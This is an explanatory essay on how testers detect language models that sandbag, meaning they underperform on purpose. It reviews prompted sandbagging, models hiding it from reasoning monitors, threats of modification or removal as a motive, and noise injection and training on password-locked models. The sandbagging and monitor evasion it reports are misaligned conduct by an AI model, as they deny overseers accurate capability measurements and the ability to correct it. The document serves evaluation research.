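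OpenAI also tested explicitly instructing models to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The instruction lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With 400 questions and three attempts at each, chance can't plausibly explain the drop. Like van der Weij's experiment, this shows that the models can sandbag on request, but it provides little evidence about whether they do so unasked.

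OpenAI then told the models to hide what they were doing from a monitor, a second model that read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor still caught nearly every case for Sol but fewer than 11% for Astra. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is a good reason to compare scores, since a gap in accuracy is visible even when the written reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging. But the tester needs a condition in which the model answers honestly. OpenAI could create one by deleting its own instruction, but a tester has no instruction to delete if the sandbagging comes from the model's training.

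The gap can also depend on the kind of task. On a set of 50 programming tasks, Sol did not sandbag even when OpenAI told it to.

### When the model doubts the threat

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on whether the model believes the threat. They gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions. In its instructions, they told it that its goal was to help as many users as possible and that its developers would modify it if it did too well on a dangerous-capability test, and they directed it to covertly underperform on such tests.

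In the plain condition, Kimi saw only the question. In the dangerous-capability condition, a note above the question said the question was part of a test of the ability to sabotage research. According to the note, Kimi had already given 10 correct answers, which was the limit, and needed to score low on this question to stay deployed.

Kimi sandbagged on 43% of questions with the note and on none without it. The researchers counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong and another model, after reading the transcript, judged the error deliberate.

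They then used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as fact. The documents described the sabotage test as real and explained what happened to models that scored too high. After this training, Kimi sandbagged on 96% of questions with the note and still on none without it.

| Kimi's response to the note | Before the training | After the training |
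|---|---|---|
| Doubted it and answered properly | 47% | 0% |
| Doubted it and sandbagged | 3% | 1% |
| Believed it and answered properly | 2% | 1% |
| Believed it and sandbagged | 40% | 95% |
| Missed it or left its view unclear | 8% | 3% |

Before the training, Kimi sandbagged in 40 of every 42 cases in which it believed the note, but in only 3 of every 50 in which it doubted the note. The original 43% sandbagging rate therefore mostly measured how often Kimi believed the note. Another model could have a low rate because it doubted the note.

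The training doesn't seem to have worked by damaging Kimi's ability, because the trained model still answered at least 116 of 132 questions correctly in the plain condition. Sandbagging also rose, from 47% to 86%, on six versions of the prompt with a different setting or a differently worded note.

Kimi was instructed to underperform, so these rates don't show that it would sandbag on its own. Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that hide their aims without being told to, by putting 13 open-weight reasoning models in situations that threatened them or their developers, for instance with decommissioning. None showed signs of hiding its aims. The Kimi experiment is better evidence that a tester can widen the gap by convincing the model that a high score will have bad consequences for it. The documents might also teach a model to misbehave, when they should only make it less guarded.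 The researchers ran several checks for this in a related experiment on honesty and found that changes in the model's tendencies explained at most a minority of the effect, though they could not fully rule out such changes.

### Asking formally and asking casually

A tester can also leave out the consequences and vary whether a question looks like part of a test. One experiment used biosecurity questions from WMDP, each rewritten in two open-ended versions. The formal version read like an exam question, and the casual one read like a message from a chat user, with loose spelling and punctuation.

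Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were told to answer wrongly if a question looked like a developer's pre-release test, and correctly if it looked like a real user's question. Their accuracy on formally worded questions was at least 50% lower than on casually worded versions of the same questions. Without those instructions, the wording made little difference, so the formal versions were not much harder. With the instructions in place, adding a line to the casual questions that announced an evaluation also cut accuracy by at least half, which suggests that the models had mostly thought the casual questions came from real users.

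These models were also following an instruction to sandbag, so the experiment shows only that the method can find sandbagging the tester has planted. When she suspects a real model, she has no honest copy for measuring the effect of wording alone. She could instead ask harmless biology questions in both styles. If formal wording lowered accuracy by 3 points on harmless questions and by 40 on dangerous ones, the effect of wording would leave 37 points unexplained.

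### An agent that its developer may remove

Every test so far has compared two conditions. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a single series of scores could be enough. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. In a survival bandit, the agent can play only until its running total crosses a limit.

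In their version, a test lasts 50 rounds. Each round, the agent picks one of five actions, and the tester scores the result from 0 for totally safe to 90 for extremely dangerous. The agent wants exactly what the tester scores as dangerous. The most dangerous action earns 78.4 points on average and the safest earns 2.4. If the running total reaches the limit, the developer removes the agent, which loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the limit, the agent gets a number of unsupervised rounds after the test, in which it can take the most dangerous action every time. The agent therefore maximises

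value = expected reward during the test + P(survival) × free rounds × 78.4

Suppose the agent has 150 points with one round of the test left. If its total stays below the limit of 200, it gets 100 free rounds, worth 7,840 points in all. The most dangerous action has a 10% chance of keeping the total below the limit, and the safest has a 97% chance. The expected value of the free rounds is 784 points if the agent takes the most dangerous action and about 7,605 if it takes the safest. A single round can yield at most 90 points, so the agent does far better by looking harmless.

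Dyer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose running total exceeds some threshold always takes the action most likely to keep it in play. The threshold is lower when more free rounds lie ahead, so the agent starts holding back earlier.

To tell such an agent from one that truly can't do anything dangerous, they compare how well each explanation predicts the scores:

ratio = P(scores if unable) / P(scores if sandbagging)

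The unable agent in the simulations always takes the safest action. In a round where a sandbagger would still have taken the most dangerous one, a score of 90 has a probability of 75% if the agent is sandbagging and 1% if it is unable, so it multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 75. A score of 0 has a probability of 1% if the agent is sandbagging and 95% if it is unable, so it divides those odds by 95. But in a round where both agents would take the safest action, any given score is as likely under one explanation as the other, and the tester learns nothing.

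The test therefore works only if the sandbagger sometimes shows what it can do. Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of scores for each kind of agent. With a limit of 500 points, the sandbagger could give several dangerous answers and did, so the test separated the two kinds almost perfectly, however many free rounds lay ahead. With limits of 200 and 100, the test got worse as the number of free rounds grew, and at 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous answer, it could become almost useless. A cautious developer would choose strict limits, but these give a dangerous agent the most reason to imitate a harmless one.

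Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is, or that it could later act freely for a long time. They acknowledge that an advanced agent might foresee the statistical test and sandbag in a way that evades it.

Applying the test to a language model would be difficult, because the tester has to know what the model wants, which answers it could give and what limit it believes applies. She also needs a good description of how a model that lacks the ability would answer. Real models that are weak in chemistry still get some questions right, so she would have to distinguish a sandbagger from models of many possible skill levels.

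### Why else a score might drop

The reason for an accuracy gap often matters little if a tester only wants to know what a model can do, because she can use the higher score. It matters a great deal if she wants to predict whether the model will hold back in other tests.

The model may take the warning as a hint, reading a prompt that says "scoring above 50% blocks deployment" as a polite request to score below 50%. Small changes in a prompt's emphasis can have large effects. In one of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 had to report measurements to an auditor, and its rate of deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when the prompt stressed that only the model's goal mattered.

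The extra text could also confuse the model. Salinas and Morstatter found that even an added space changed some of ChatGPT's answers. A few more experimental conditions help separate these explanations.

| Condition | Model protects its deployment | Model follows a hint | Model gets confused by extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | High score | High score | High score |
| Neutral note of the same length | High | High | Low |
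| High score blocks deployment | Low | Low | Low |
| Low score blocks deployment | High | High | Low |
| High score blocks deployment, but the prompt asks for full effort regardless | Low | High | Low |

The reversed threat is a particularly good control for confusion because it uses almost the same words as the original. It can't separate the first two explanations, since a model that follows hints would also score high when the note hints at a high score. The last condition can separate them only if the score stays low despite a clear request for full effort, which would show that the model isn't just trying to please. If the score recovers, the tester still can't tell which explanation is right, because a model with a mild preference for being deployed might follow a direct instruction anyway.

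Kimi's plain condition had no note, so comparing it with the dangerous-capability condition doesn't by itself rule out confusion. The rise from 43% to 96% is stronger evidence against confusion, because the note was the same before and after the training.

Role-play is harder to exclude. Human writing includes many stories about machines that fear being switched off, and a model trained on it may play that part when a prompt sets the scene. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as having a model recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. In a sandbagging test, the prompt could state that a high score moves the questions to a different archive. If accuracy drops there too, the threat to the model isn't the cause. If it drops only when the story threatens an AI, the model may be protecting itself or acting out a familiar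 plot. The tester could then mention the threat in passing during realistic work, where there is less of a story to act out. A model that sandbags only as part of a role is still a problem if real evaluations suggest the same role.

On dangerous topics, a model may also refuse for safety reasons. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score was 90%. The 90% is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. To avoid mistaking refusals for sandbagging, a tester can count them separately in both conditions. She can also use harmless questions, as Haroen and colleagues did, so that the model has no safety reason to refuse.

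Finally, some apparent sandbagging is just inconsistency. Haroen and colleagues looked only at questions that Kimi had answered correctly in the plain condition, and OpenAI used a similar rule when it tested its monitors. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and a tester repeats only the questions it got right the first time, the model will miss about 20% of them without holding back. Running the plain condition twice would show how many of these misses to expect. Haroen and colleagues also required signs of intent in the transcript to avoid counting such misses as sandbagging, but that check would work less well on a model that can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, as Astra can.

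## Predicting full-effort performance from component skills

Rewards and penalties reveal withheld effort only if the model responds to them. A tester can avoid this problem by estimating ability without changing the incentives. She tests each skill that a task requires, predicts how well the model would do if it used all of them, and counts any shortfall in its actual performance as unused capability.

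Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a formula for goal-directedness:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

The random score is what a model would get by acting at random, and the predicted score is what it would get by using its skills fully. A ratio of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can have a ratio of 1 and still do the task badly. A ratio above 1 would mean the tester had underestimated the model's skills.

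### Building towers from noisy measurements

The tasks take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The heights aren't given, but the model can measure any block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model is told in its instructions that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

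Averaging repeated measurements makes the model less likely to rank the blocks wrongly. Suppose the second-tallest block is 8 cm and the third-tallest is 7 cm. If the model measures each block once, the shorter one will look taller about 17% of the time, compared with about 3% if it averages four measurements of each.

To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate test in which its only job was to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors and used them to simulate 10,000 towers:

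1. Take a set of block heights from the main task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the measuring test.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest.
4. Record their true combined height.

The average of these heights is the predicted score. For the random score, they picked two blocks at random.

Take an invented case with blocks of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm. The best tower is 17 cm and a random pair averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's own towers average 16.2 cm, then

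goal-directedness = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

The model's towers are 95% as tall as the best possible tower, but the model achieved only two thirds of the improvement over chance that its measuring skill allowed.

Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In the first, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. The component tests are listing possible arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best one. In the second, the model also has to stack the blocks, and the environment sometimes replaces its action with a random one or shows it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The third combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

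### What the models left unused

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their shortfall could be due to chance.

The models often took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then didn't take them and built a worse tower than it could have.

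The number of measurements can be misleading, because finding the two tallest blocks takes less precision than stating a height. In another run, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two only once each, and built the best possible tower. The ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on the tower.

Everitt and colleagues also tried changing Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort directly. The model built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Neither message contains advice about building towers, so a change in effort is the most likely explanation. The encouragement did not bring the model up to its predicted score, but, as with promised money, it may just have been a weak incentive.

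The shortfall might also occur because models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time, then asked for a tower in the same conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

These are old models, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed an agent's surroundings while keeping the task equally difficult, and found that the agent mostly still pursued its goal. That paper is more recent but doesn't replicate the earlier study, and we don't know how today's leading models would score on the block tasks.

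The ratio also fails to detect low effort when the model tries equally little in the component tests. The predicted score depends on those tests, so a model that measures carelessly in them will seem to have little measuring skill. If it is equally careless in the main task, its ratio will be 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible for a model that puts less effort into long tasks. But a model that sandbagged on every test could look fully goal-directed.

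### Is combining skills a skill of its own?

The simulation also assumes that a model loses no performance when it combines its skills. If combining them takes a further skill, a model that lacks it will fall short of the prediction however hard it tries, and the tester will mistake limited capability for a lack of effort.

There is a lot of evidence that combining skills can be hard. In 2022, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", the share of cases in which a model gets two steps right separately but fails when it has to do them together. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the gap in newer models. For instance, a model may know which country a park is in and what that country's capital is, but fail to name the capital when given only the park. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, since the answer is only a word or two.

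He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a much larger gap on a programming exercise where models had to work out several branches of a problem and then merge the results. A small Qwen3 model was nearly perfect at the individual steps, but its accuracy on the whole exercise collapsed as the problems grew. Rewarding it for correct single steps hardly helped, while rewarding correct answers to whole problems helped a lot, though its accuracy still dropped sharply on longer ones.

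Accuracy can drop even when no skill is missing, because small errors add up. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026), Qwen3-8B completed 85% of web tasks with three familiar components but only 19% of those with eight. If each component had failed independently at the same rate, the success rate with eight would have been 0.85^(8/3) ≈ 65%. Everitt and colleagues' simulation accounts for this accumulation by drawing a new error for every block. By that method, only the drop from 65% to 19% would count as low goal-directedness, but much of that drop could come from difficulty in handling so many components at once.

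By the same arithmetic, better single skills can produce a larger gain on questions that combine them. If a question needs two skills and accuracy on each rises from 70% to 80%, accuracy on the question rises from 49% to 64%, a gain of 15 points with no change in how well the model combines them. This weakens one argument for a separate combining skill. *TimeThink* (2026) reports that training raised a model's accuracy by 10 points on single skills and by 18 points on one group of questions that combined them, and argues that better single skills could not have produced the larger gain.

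*Select and Improve* (2026) offers better evidence. It took models that could solve single algebra problems and trained them on chains of three to five problems, with a reward for correct answers. Models that had already seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially, while the others didn't improve at all. The reward should have made any models that were holding back try harder, so the second group probably lacked a skill. This isn't certain, because a reward can't reinforce effort that a model never makes. In an earlier study, which the paper acknowledges, models did learn to combine skills without such examples.

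A limit on capability sometimes looks like fading effort. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At each turn, the model saw one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

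Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time, much as the unpaid American students left more questions blank towards the end of their test. But when the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, its later accuracy improved, and when they inserted more errors, it got worse, so the models were partly copying their own mistakes. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. A tester who sees a model's work get worse over time should therefore check whether it recovers once she corrects its earlier errors.

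Helping a model with part of a task can show where it gets stuck. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had failed and supplied the answer to the first step, then the first two, and so on, until the model succeeded. They warn that testing skills in isolation can overestimate how well a model will do on a whole task. Their method can find which combinations of skills cause trouble, but it can't rule out low effort, because a model making little effort would also do better with less work left to do.

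This objection probably doesn't matter much for the simplest block task. Picking the two largest of five numbers is easy, and Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always identified how to approach the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro even wrote that it should measure more. The objection is stronger for the tasks that involve stacking. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. They may have put in less effort, or struggled to keep track of a plan while carrying it out.

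### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A tester can also ask the same question many times and see whether the model makes the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

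Suppose two models each answer five multiple-choice questions many times, and both get 60% right overall. Model C gets the same three questions right every time and always gives the same wrong answers to the other two. On each question, Model D picks the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time.

One of the paper's scoring rules uses squared distances. On each question, D's average answer puts 0.6 on the correct option instead of 1, and 0.4 on a wrong option instead of 0. D's bias² is therefore 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and its variance is 0.48.

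| Total over five questions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 0 | 2.4 |
| Error | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 60% |

If the tester takes each model's most common answer to each question over many runs, C still scores 60% but D scores 100%. D could therefore do better than its average score suggested, though not necessarily by trying harder.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They found that when models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This was also true of longer attempts compared with shorter ones at the same question, even though both had similar accuracy.

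Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' remaining errors. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or grew with model size, though that trend is noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

The result for reasoning length may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers regardless of the model.

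Consistent errors have several causes, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for motives. A model that learned a false date will repeat it in every run, and so will a model that knows the right date and is hiding it. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. One of the Hot Mess researchers replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers don't want. But even if every schemer produces bias, most bias could still come from ignorance.

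Withheld effort also doesn't always show up as bias. A sandbagging model could aim for a low total score and vary which questions it misses.

| | The model can't do better | The model is holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | It has learned something false | It always picks the same wrong option |
| Answers vary between runs | It is guessing | It misses questions at random |

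The split between bias and variance tells a tester which row she is in, but she needs to know the column.

### What is left after accounting for capability

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) compares different models, rather than repeated runs of one model, on how well they work out what a user wants. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and the model asks questions until it decides to act. The alignment measure is how highly the model then ranks the user's true task among 15 candidates.

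Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on online shopping, professional work and programming. As the measure of capability in each area, they used how well the models did when the task was clear from the start. In shopping, all 14 were about equally capable, yet their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Capability explained 43% of the variation in alignment between models in professional work and 50% in programming. The researchers attribute another 39% in each of these two areas to a component unrelated to capability, although the evidence for this component is borderline in professional work (p = 0.055).

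The 39% could reflect ability as well as effort. It is "unrelated to capability" only in the sense that it is unrelated to scores on clearly specified tasks, and those scores don't measure the ability to ask good questions. For example, GPT-5.4 is a capable model, but when requests were vague, it typically stopped asking questions after one or two turns. That could be due to low effort or to a weaker ability to ask good questions.

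Dai and colleagues' other results suggest that this ability matters a lot. When models were given transcripts of shopping conversations in which a human had asked the questions, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation but had trouble producing one. Training also helped a small Qwen3.5 model find the right product more often, and its conversations became slightly shorter, so the improvement seems to come more from better questions than from greater persistence.

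Measurement error could inflate the separate component too. Suppose capability explained 60% of the variation in alignment, but a fifth of the variation in the capability scores was noise. Measured capability would then explain only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and some of the missing 12 points could appear as a separate component. The researchers took the capability scores for professional work and programming from a public leaderboard, but ran their own conversations with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A model that depends heavily on reasoning might therefore do worse in the conversations than its leaderboard score suggests.

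Models that did well in one area also tended to do well in the others, even after the researchers adjusted for capability. This pattern is consistent with a lasting trait, but the trait could be a skill, a habit of stopping early or a tendency to follow instructions closely. The prompt told the models to keep conversations concise, so GPT-5.4 may have been following that instruction. The insurers' correlation test is similarly ambiguous between type and effort.

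A tester could check whether effort plays a part by giving the same model a different reason to keep asking questions, one that doesn't hint at what the user wants. For example, she could tell GPT-5.4 that the user has plenty of time. If the model then asked more questions and identified the right task more often, at least some of its shortfall came from stopping too soon.

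## Testing for hidden knowledge through wrong answers, noise and training

Component tests miss a model that holds back on all of them. A tester can also look for signs of knowledge in the model's wrong answers, or alter the model and see whether its score rises. Like component tests, these methods don't require her to know the model's goals.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

When psychologists suspect that someone is faking memory loss, one tool they can use is a forced-choice test, in which the person must pick one of the answers offered and guess if she doesn't know. Someone who remembers nothing should score at about chance. Someone who scores much worse must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

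Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. If it guesses every time, it gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Chance that a guesser does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 15 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,300 |

A score of 10 would be strong evidence that the model knew many of the answers. If it avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the other questions, it must have known about 60, because guessing on the remaining 40 would produce about 10 correct answers. If it had answered honestly, it would have scored about 70.

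The same model could also hold back without scoring below chance. If it missed 45 of the 60 answers it knows, it would score 15 + 10 = 25, the same as a guesser. If it missed only 20, it would score 50, well above chance, but the lost 20 points might keep it under a safety threshold. The test therefore catches only models that score below chance, and a model rarely needs to score that low to look safe.

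The argument also assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. If the questions contain tempting wrong answers, an ignorant model can score below 25% without failing on purpose. A tester can check for this by giving the same questions to weaker models she trusts, which should also pick the tempting answers.

Many people who fake an impairment avoid exaggerating it too much. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced-choice tests caught 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and cleared about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of fakers said they had avoided the right answers. Another 45% to 50% had mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing.

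In their own experiment, Orthey and colleagues studied 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and used the second strategy. The students' total scores did not reveal the pretence. But people who try to act randomly tend to switch too often, in about 60% of cases instead of 50%. Over 100 questions, counting the switches between right and wrong answers separated the students from simulated guessers with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. That is far too weak to judge one person by.

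Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) examined results from 1,032 people in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*. They found that people were more likely to score below chance on at least one of several tests than on a single test. In two of the three tests they compared, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Someone testing AI models could likewise use several tests and include sections that seem hard, but running more tests also produces more false alarms. With ten independent tests and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, an honest guesser has about a 10% chance of failing at least one.

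Clinicians also see scores that are suspiciously low but well above chance. The review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of faking, but says researchers still need to clarify what these intermediate scores mean. A model that lowered its score from 70 to 50 would be in this intermediate range.

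### Small models that kept picking E

A test for below-chance scores can miss models that underperform deliberately. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) gave three small models ten-option questions in four subjects and told them to underperform as if they were much weaker. Guessing would give a score of 10%. With 500 questions per subject, a score of 6% would have been clearly distinguishable from guessing, but the lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%.

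The instruction had little effect on Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which repeated 61% to 89% of their honest answers, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B changed its answers mainly by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points after Cacioli told it to do badly.

Asking for the least likely answer worked better than a general request to underperform. With the more specific instruction, Qwen got 2.4% right in economics and Phi got 3% right in psychology. Both models could therefore recognise right answers and avoid them, but the general request didn't make them do so. Llama scored at least 10% in every subject, whatever the instruction.

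In a follow-up the same month, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli tested whether Llama preferred E because the most plausible wrong answers tended to be there. The test rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after it, which suggests that the placement of plausible wrong answers didn't cause the preference. With the options rotated, Llama got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

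The result of the test Cacioli had chosen in advance was less clear. The test required Llama to give the same letter to the same question in more than half of cases, but Llama did so in only 37%. Llama leaned towards E overall, but the content still affected which questions got that answer. The pattern also varied between the studies, although they used the same models and questions. In the first, Llama had chosen E only 32% of the time, and Phi had shown a preference for J that did not reappear.

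Llama's 4% is well below chance, but probably because the model tends to neglect option A, not because it recognised the right answer and avoided it. A tester using the below-chance test could therefore mistake this habit for hidden knowledge. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions prevents this, because a model that picks letters without reading the options will then score 10% on average.

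A sudden preference for certain answer positions could be a sign of sandbagging, and a tester can check for it without access to a model's weights. But only one small model has clearly shown the pattern, on explicit instruction, and Cacioli doesn't know how often a model that isn't sandbagging would show it in response to other unusual prompts. A more capable model might avoid right answers, which the test is designed to detect, or aim for a believable score, as many of the human fakers did. A below-chance score is rare but strong evidence of sandbagging, but a model without one could still be holding back.

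### Adding noise to the weights

A tester with access to a model's weights can try to disrupt the sandbagging directly. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, make small random changes to the weights and test the model again. These changes usually lower an ordinary model's score, and larger ones lower it more. In a sandbagging model, they may also damage the mechanism that makes it underperform. If that mechanism is more fragile than the skill itself, the score goes up.

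Tice and colleagues found such rises in models of several sizes and designs, and with different ways of making them sandbag. Noise also restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to.

The method did less well in a tougher trial. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used it on two models that they had trained to underperform, and calculated

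improvement ratio = best score at any noise level / score without noise

The researchers had typically seen a ratio of about 2 in models that sandbagged because of a prompt. The two trained models averaged a ratio of 1.09 on tasks where they were holding back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but too small and inconsistent to show whether any one model is sandbagging. Adding noise raised one sandbagger's score by up to a quarter on two sets of questions, but it often raised the score almost as much after the researchers had unlocked the model's full ability.

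Perhaps a model prompted to sandbag has to keep applying the instruction as it works, and noise can easily interrupt this, while training builds the habit more firmly into the weights. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Luck can also raise the ratio, because the ratio uses the best of several scores. Suppose noise has no effect on a model that gets 50% right, and a tester tries five noise levels with 100 new questions at each. The best of the five scores will average about 56%, which gives a ratio of 1.12. She can avoid this bias by choosing the noise level on one set of questions and measuring the rise on another. That requires even more runs, which use a lot of compute when an agent has to work for a long time on each task.

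### Five models and a team that didn't know which were honest

Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested noise as part of a larger exercise published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had to identify which ones did, without knowing how the first team had trained them.

The sandbaggers were password-locked models, a kind of model organism that *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had used earlier. Researchers train such a model to answer like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a particular cue. Adding the cue shows that the ability is still there, which a tester can't normally verify. The cue must not help with the task, for the same reason that a promised reward must not contain a hint.

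The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious. The table shows how likely the second team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before the team could train it | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
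| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest and small, but padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

Some of these figures are probably exaggerated, because the team could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. But the team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

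In that round, the team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. The prompts misled the team because honest models often improved as much as sandbaggers, sometimes after text unrelated to the task. Classifiers that look for internal signs of deception pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

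Yew was a copy of the small model that the team was using as its honest reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. For example, when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, the team took this as a possible sign of sandbagging.

### Training on one correct answer

In the second round, the team could also train the models. For each task, it took one correct solution by a stronger model, trained the suspected model on that solution many times and kept the version with the highest score. The team caught Cedar because its scores rose on the tasks where it had been holding back, and ended up higher than its scores with the password.

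The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. When it later did, a single demonstration raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points. One correct example from the right task was therefore enough to recover both sandbaggers' full performance.

Training improved honest models too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Keeping the best version after training also inflates the gains somewhat, as it does in the tests with noise.

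Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the tasks in a test, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. A tester then gets the higher score, but she can't tell from it whether the model had been badly prompted or had withheld effort.

The training examples have to come from the right task. Cedar gained 17 points on hacking tasks after training on a science question, but Oak gained nothing on hacking tasks from training on other tasks. A tester who trains a model on harmless questions and sees no change on dangerous ones can't rule out that the model is sandbagging only on the dangerous ones.

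The recovery from one example is impressive, but the final game included only two sandbaggers, both based on the same Llama model. They had also learned to underperform automatically, without any goal of their own. A model that underperforms for a reason might behave well while it can tell it is being trained, then underperform again afterwards. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove for such reasons.

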